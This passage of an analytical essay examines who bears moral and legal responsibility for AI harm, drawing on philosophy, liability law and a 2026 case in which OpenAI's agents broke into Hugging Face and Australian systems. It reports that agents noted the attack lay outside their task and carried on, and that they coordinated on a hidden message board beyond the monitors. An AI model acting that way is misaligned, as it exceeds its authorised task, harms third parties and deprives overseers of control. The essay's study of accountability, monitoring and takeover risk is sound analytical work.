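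The case for a responsibility gap would be stronger if a developer had taken every reasonable precaution and its AI still behaved unexpectedly. Even then, the developer would have chosen to build something it could not fully predict. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article on autonomous weapons, that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If he is right, a developer that expects a responsibility gap has a reason not to deploy the system and can't use the gap as an excuse afterward.

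One could also try to blame the AI. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then went ahead, which would be strong evidence of guilt if a human hacker had done it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that may feel nothing can deserve blame. Blaming it would do little for the victims and would help the developer avoid blame.

### When nobody chose the result

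Competition can cause harm that many people foresaw and to which each contributed only a little. Dennis Thompson described this problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. After a government failure, people often blame the official at the top, who may have known nothing about it, or they blame the whole organization, without distinguishing an employee who protested from one who falsified the records. Thompson thought we could still ask what each person had done, what they had known and whether they could have acted differently.

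It isn't always easy to blame an individual. OpenAI had a warning in May, when one team saw agents using a message board, but perhaps no single employee knew enough to be at fault for ignoring it. In later work, Thompson argued that some people are responsible for how an organization is designed. By that standard, whoever should have made sure such warnings reached the right people can deserve blame, even if they never heard of the message board.

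This works less well for a whole economy, because nobody designed it. The freight manager who replaces her dispatchers with AI, for example, is only responding to her competitors. Glover illustrates such small contributions with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean. The bandits leave with as much food as before, each believing he has harmed nobody.

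Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, people who contribute to it are each responsible for a share, even if nobody could notice what any one of them did. Gradual disempowerment seems to be this kind of harm. On this view, a company that automates one department and a ministry that lets AI draft one regulation would each be responsible for a small share of it. A sudden AI takeover is different, because it either happens or it doesn't. Glover compares that kind of case to an election, in which a vote that doesn't change the winner may have no effect.

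Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to dividing harm into shares because a person can belong to a group that does harm without having made any difference to it. Kagan thinks individual acts do make a difference when many people cause harm together, at least on average. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads to an order for 25 birds, so each purchase adds one chicken to the shop's orders on average.

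AI researchers could apply this reasoning to themselves. If their company would postpone a dangerous model once 50 of them refused to work on it, any one refusal might be the fiftieth. The philosopher Mark Budolfson replies that real supply chains have slack, so the chance that one purchase changes anything may be much lower than one in 25. An AI company also has slack if it can replace the researchers who refuse, and it will have more as AI takes over research. Employees therefore probably have more influence now than they will later.

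In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and argued that it may be the worst tyranny, because "there is no one left who could even be asked to answer" for what is being done. Kulveit and colleagues' imagined minister, who has to ask an AI what her own rules do, would fit this description. But Arendt did not think people in such a system were innocent. When Nazi officials said at their trials that they had only been cogs in a machine, she thought the right response was to ask why they had become cogs and why they had remained so.

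Her question fits people who ran death camps better than it fits a freight manager. Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, tried to describe what ordinary people owe when they take part in an unjust system without doing anything obviously wrong. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who loses her apartment and cannot afford another. Her landlord, the rental agents and her employer all follow the rules, and some are kind to her, yet she may become homeless. Young thinks looking for a culprit would be a mistake. In her view, everyone whose actions help keep the housing market as it is shares a responsibility to change it, which they can only do together.

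On this account, how much a person should do depends on their power, their benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organize. The head of Nvidia should do a great deal about AI because he has power, and a shareholder should do something because she profits. The freight company's dispatchers share the responsibility because they have a strong interest in change. This can sound harsh, since they are the people who lose their jobs. Employees of AI laboratories can organize easily. In July, more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

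Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, disagreed with her about blame. If people have a duty to help change a system and do nothing for years, they have failed in that duty, and it seems reasonable to blame them. Nussbaum's objection is convincing. An AI executive who accepts today that the industry should slow down may not deserve blame for joining the race, but would deserve some if they had still done nothing about it by 2028.

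### Whether powerlessness is an illusion

Ben Rhodes, a former foreign policy adviser to Barack Obama, writes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026) that the powerlessness claimed by the people with the most influence over AI is "an illusion." He describes how they pass responsibility around. AI companies say only the government can slow them down, and the government says the market will set the pace. Investors assume everything will somehow work out. When critics ask why nobody stops, both the companies and the government mention China.

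He lists several things they could do, including standard safety tests before a model's release, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a ban on certain uses. If the government refuses to regulate, he wants the companies to agree on a pause or a significant slowdown. He also thinks that as AI systems show more ability to act on their own, their developers should have a greater obligation to prove that humans can stay in control.

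The people Rhodes describes are not equally powerless. A company cannot give orders to its competitors, but the US government can regulate all of them within the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is located. The excuse of powerlessness is therefore weakest when US officials use it. Rhodes recounts that Trump, speaking by phone to a technology conference, said that robots would not take over and called the whole thing "a hoax." Trump was denying that there was anything to prevent, rather than claiming that he was powerless to prevent it.

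Rhodes criticizes Amodei for warning about AI without changing course, as if he could not control his own company. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, an earlier UIC Law Library review of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, similarly objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, although leaders like him choose to take part in it. Amodei's essay does call humanity's passage through technological adolescence "inevitable."

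The complaint fits Amodei's January essay better than his September essay, where he argues that companies can and should slow down. He also committed Anthropic to a first step that did not depend on anyone else. Outside evaluators would get lasting access to the company, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Rhodes wrote two weeks after this announcement, so he was unfair to say that nothing had changed. Still, Anthropic has kept releasing stronger models. This is consistent with Amodei's plan, which does not require companies to stop training, but it also means that Anthropic has so far given up little to follow the plan.

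The best defense of the companies is that stopping alone might achieve very little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says one laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in front. If the most careful developers stopped and the least careful caught up, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Lawfare also says a single laboratory's pause would accomplish little, but considers a pause by frontier developers a possible responsible course.

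That defense is reasonable, but a company can easily promise to stop when others do while nobody can check whether they have. The value of the promise depends on how hard the company works to make such checks possible. Anthropic has said it will help build them, so people will be able to judge it on the results.

Some of the work does need governments. American competition law may prevent rival companies from agreeing to slow down together, and Amodei says that some useful coordination would need the government's support. A company also can't negotiate with China about inspections. OpenAI went further in June and argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That principle is sound in a democracy, but it also suits a company whose government does not want to regulate it.

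In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why companies that wanted regulation asked for so little of it. Lawmakers can take several years to act, and AI did not yet look dangerous enough to persuade them, so safety advocates, including Anthropic, focused on modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls. This account of the politics is probably accurate, but the companies are partly responsible for legislators being unable to keep up, because they set the pace of AI development.

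Individuals face the same choice as companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Executive Functions' interview *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* discusses a laboratory leader who made the opposite decision and keeps building AI despite worrying about it. One speaker mentions "hypocrisy" but doubts that the world would be any safer if the leader became a professor, because the race would continue without him.

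Glover discusses people who refuse to take part in something wrong whatever the consequences. He names their principle after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover worries that such people protect their own integrity while others suffer the consequences. A careful engineer who resigns, for example, may leave her work to a careless one. But Glover thinks we can admire someone's character and still consider their decision a mistake. Conversely, a laboratory leader might be right to stay even if he stays partly out of ambition.

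Resigning in public can also achieve more than staying, for the reasons Glover gives about influence. Coxon's departure was in the news days before Amodei called for a slowdown, though there is no evidence that one led to the other.

The race also does not excuse every decision a company makes. The fear of falling behind may explain why OpenAI kept training more capable agents, but it does much less to explain why OpenAI tested them without the monitors. No competitor forced OpenAI to do that, and it would probably have kept its lead if it had used the monitors.

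## Who answers for AI harm in law and in practice

OpenAI's choice to test its agents without the monitors could matter in court too. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Under strict liability, they must pay even if they were careful, and many countries apply this rule to companies whose defective products injure someone. Either way, the defendant has to be a person, a company or a government, because nobody can sue an AI model, and it owns nothing.

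### Whether a company can blame its AI

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal called this argument remarkable and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

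California has since ruled out the argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted." The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far others were at fault. A developer can therefore still argue that no reasonable company would have expected its agent to act as it did. AB 316 does little for victims of harm that really was unforeseeable, so part of the responsibility gap remains.

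When a harm was foreseeable, the dispute is usually about how much care was enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if *B* < *PL*. If monitors costing $100,000 would have prevented a breakout that had a 1% chance of doing $50 million of damage, *PL* is $500,000, so a reasonable company would have run them. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and victims can seldom find the numbers because the evidence is on the developer's computers.

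The European Union has tried to help with that problem through its revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows it is likely. A company can still escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defense.

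Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, or damage to private property or data. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it, and the model behind most of the attack was also never on sale. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered businesses as well. If a victim showed that a company had been careless in a relevant way, a court could have presumed that the carelessness led to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

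### Duties before anyone is hurt

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since January, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All of them must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

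The attack on Hugging Face may not have counted as a critical safety incident under California law. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents used a hidden message board, so lawyers could argue over whether that part applies. Even when a developer has to report an incident, it must tell the state, not the organization its model attacked.

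The fines are small. California's can reach $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing power every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's can reach $3 million for a repeated violation.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The victims of the 2026 incidents could not rely on OpenAI to tell them promptly. Hugging Face and Transluce found much of the activity themselves, and Australia waited nearly four weeks to hear about the Medicare intrusion. Görgen (2026) adds in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the company wrote to a public mailbox, then left the intrusion off a list of incidents it published days later. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations by September 30.

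A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. The suit appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST argues that an attack by OpenAI's agents broke California's anti-hacking law, and it cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

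Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI, so LASST has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's argument may succeed. But AB 316 concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff," and OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

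LASST must also meet the anti-hacking law's requirement that the defendant acted "knowingly." It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). AB 316 removes an excuse, but it doesn't prove what anybody knew. The *New York Times* has reported that employees warned managers about poor monitoring months before the attack and were told that tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. That would help LASST, although knowing that tests are badly monitored is different from knowing that agents are breaking into another company.

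LASST's suit seeks an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would prohibit knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through AI agents. Such access is already illegal, but a company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court. LASST's founder hopes that threat would change how the whole industry develops models.

### What the authorities have done

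State and federal officials have stronger tools than a nonprofit, because they can demand documents without first proving an injury.

| Who acted | Main step in 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | Sued OpenAI and Altman in June; sought a temporary injunction on September 28 | To stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation in September; announced a subpoena by October 2 | To learn about model security and decide whether OpenAI is legally accountable |
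| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Opened an inquiry in the summer; subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October | To look for unfair or deceptive practices |

None of these steps decided whether a company had broken the law.

The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the broadest. The agency confirmed it on September 30 and planned to ask METR for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Curi (2026) reported the subpoenas in *Scoop* on October 15. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* described demands for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

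The FTC enforces a consumer protection law, which doesn't easily cover attacks on a company and several governments. It would have to show that a practice injured consumers or misled them. Deception is probably easier to prove, for example if a company had advertised safeguards that it switched off. For a first offense under its general powers, the FTC usually obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties only if the company breaks it.

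Companies already treat lawsuits over AI harm as a business risk. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

### The White House accord

On the day LASST sued, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a document that he called "morally binding." The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

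1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, in training and in use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

No public authority receives the reports, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking it. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" but did not specify any. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse. He did not mention the FTC, which was already investigating two of the signatories.

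The accord's defenders make different claims for it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility," while Amodei called it only "a start." Zuckerberg, who circulated an early version, also called it a start. Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. Speed is a better argument, because Congress was deadlocked on AI and the companies could begin hiring auditors at once. The text also allows for later laws, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

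Görgen objects that the companies which failed to contain their own agents won the right to police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Outside auditors are also limited by the access they get. Around the time of the signing, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. One of the three had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research for the Hugging Face review.

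The energy company Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee on its board, but it still collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. Congress responded by creating a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no similar body.

The accord might still have more legal force than its signatories expect. If a company falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, regulators could treat the claim as deceptive. A court could use the four layers as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. Under the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore warnings of serious illegality. Directors who receive regular audit reports would find it hard to say they knew nothing. Such suits rarely succeed, though, and any money goes to the company instead of the people it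 harmed.

On December 4, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others had made further voluntary promises, agreeing to ten principles negotiated in Britain.

### When a government is responsible

Under international law, a government is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. The acts of its army and agencies are attributable to it even when those bodies exceed their orders. If a military AI agent broke into a foreign hospital, the government that deployed it probably could not avoid responsibility by saying that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

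A government is usually not responsible for a private company's acts. It becomes responsible if it directs or controls them, gives the company official powers to exercise, or later adopts the acts as its own. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986. The United States had trained, armed and paid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that it was not responsible for their abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they took place. The United States did far less to bring about OpenAI's intrusion in Australia, so it is very unlikely to be responsible on the ground of control.

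A government can also be at fault for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the same court later ruled that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. By analogy, the United States might be responsible if it learned that an American company's agents were attacking Australia and did nothing. But OpenAI did not discover the June intrusion until August, so the government could hardly have stopped it. States also disagree about whether this duty applies to hacking.

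Even a country with a good case may have nowhere to bring it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments consent. The United States withdrew its general consent during Nicaragua's case against it, and the People's Republic of China has never given general consent. When Nicaragua won and asked the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, the United States vetoed the resolution. National courts are rarely an alternative, because governments are largely immune from suits in one another's courts.

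Companies have no such immunity. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting by warning police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. Australia could bring a similar case over Medicare, though it would have to prove a loss. A poorer country might struggle to pay for such a case or fear losing access to the company's models.

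### Which dangers the law reaches

Of the three dangers, the law handles misaligned AI best, provided the damage is limited. After the July attack, the developer was identifiable and had plenty of money, detailed records showed what the agents did, and more than one working court could hear a case.

Liability deters a company less as the possible damage grows beyond what the company is worth. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September. Suppose a company worth that much takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only the $1.4 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $14 billion. If the AI killed everyone, no one could sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for such risks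 while courts can still enforce payment.

Timing matters even more if a few people try to take power. A coup is a serious crime almost everywhere, but prosecutors can charge the plotters only if they fail, because successful plotters control the prosecutors. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that former presidents are immune from prosecution for some official acts and presumed immune for the rest, which might protect a president who misused AI agents before openly breaking the law. Owners who grow very powerful by selling a better product may have broken no law, since American antitrust law punishes the abuse of a monopoly and not size alone.

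The rules against a rival state are clear but hard to enforce. The UN Charter forbids conquest. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued it.

The law can do little about harm from competition that nobody directs, partly because many companies contribute to it and partly because the law often doesn't recognize the harm as an injury. Courts can sometimes handle the first problem. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken to sue its manufacturers, even though they could not identify which one had made the pills, and divided the damages by market share. But those women had injuries that the law recognized. A dispatcher who loses her job because a competitor's AI is cheaper usually has no legal claim, and neither does a citizen whose government has let AI write rules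 that no minister understands. A legislature would first have to make some of this conduct illegal, for example by requiring that a person, rather than an AI, make certain decisions.
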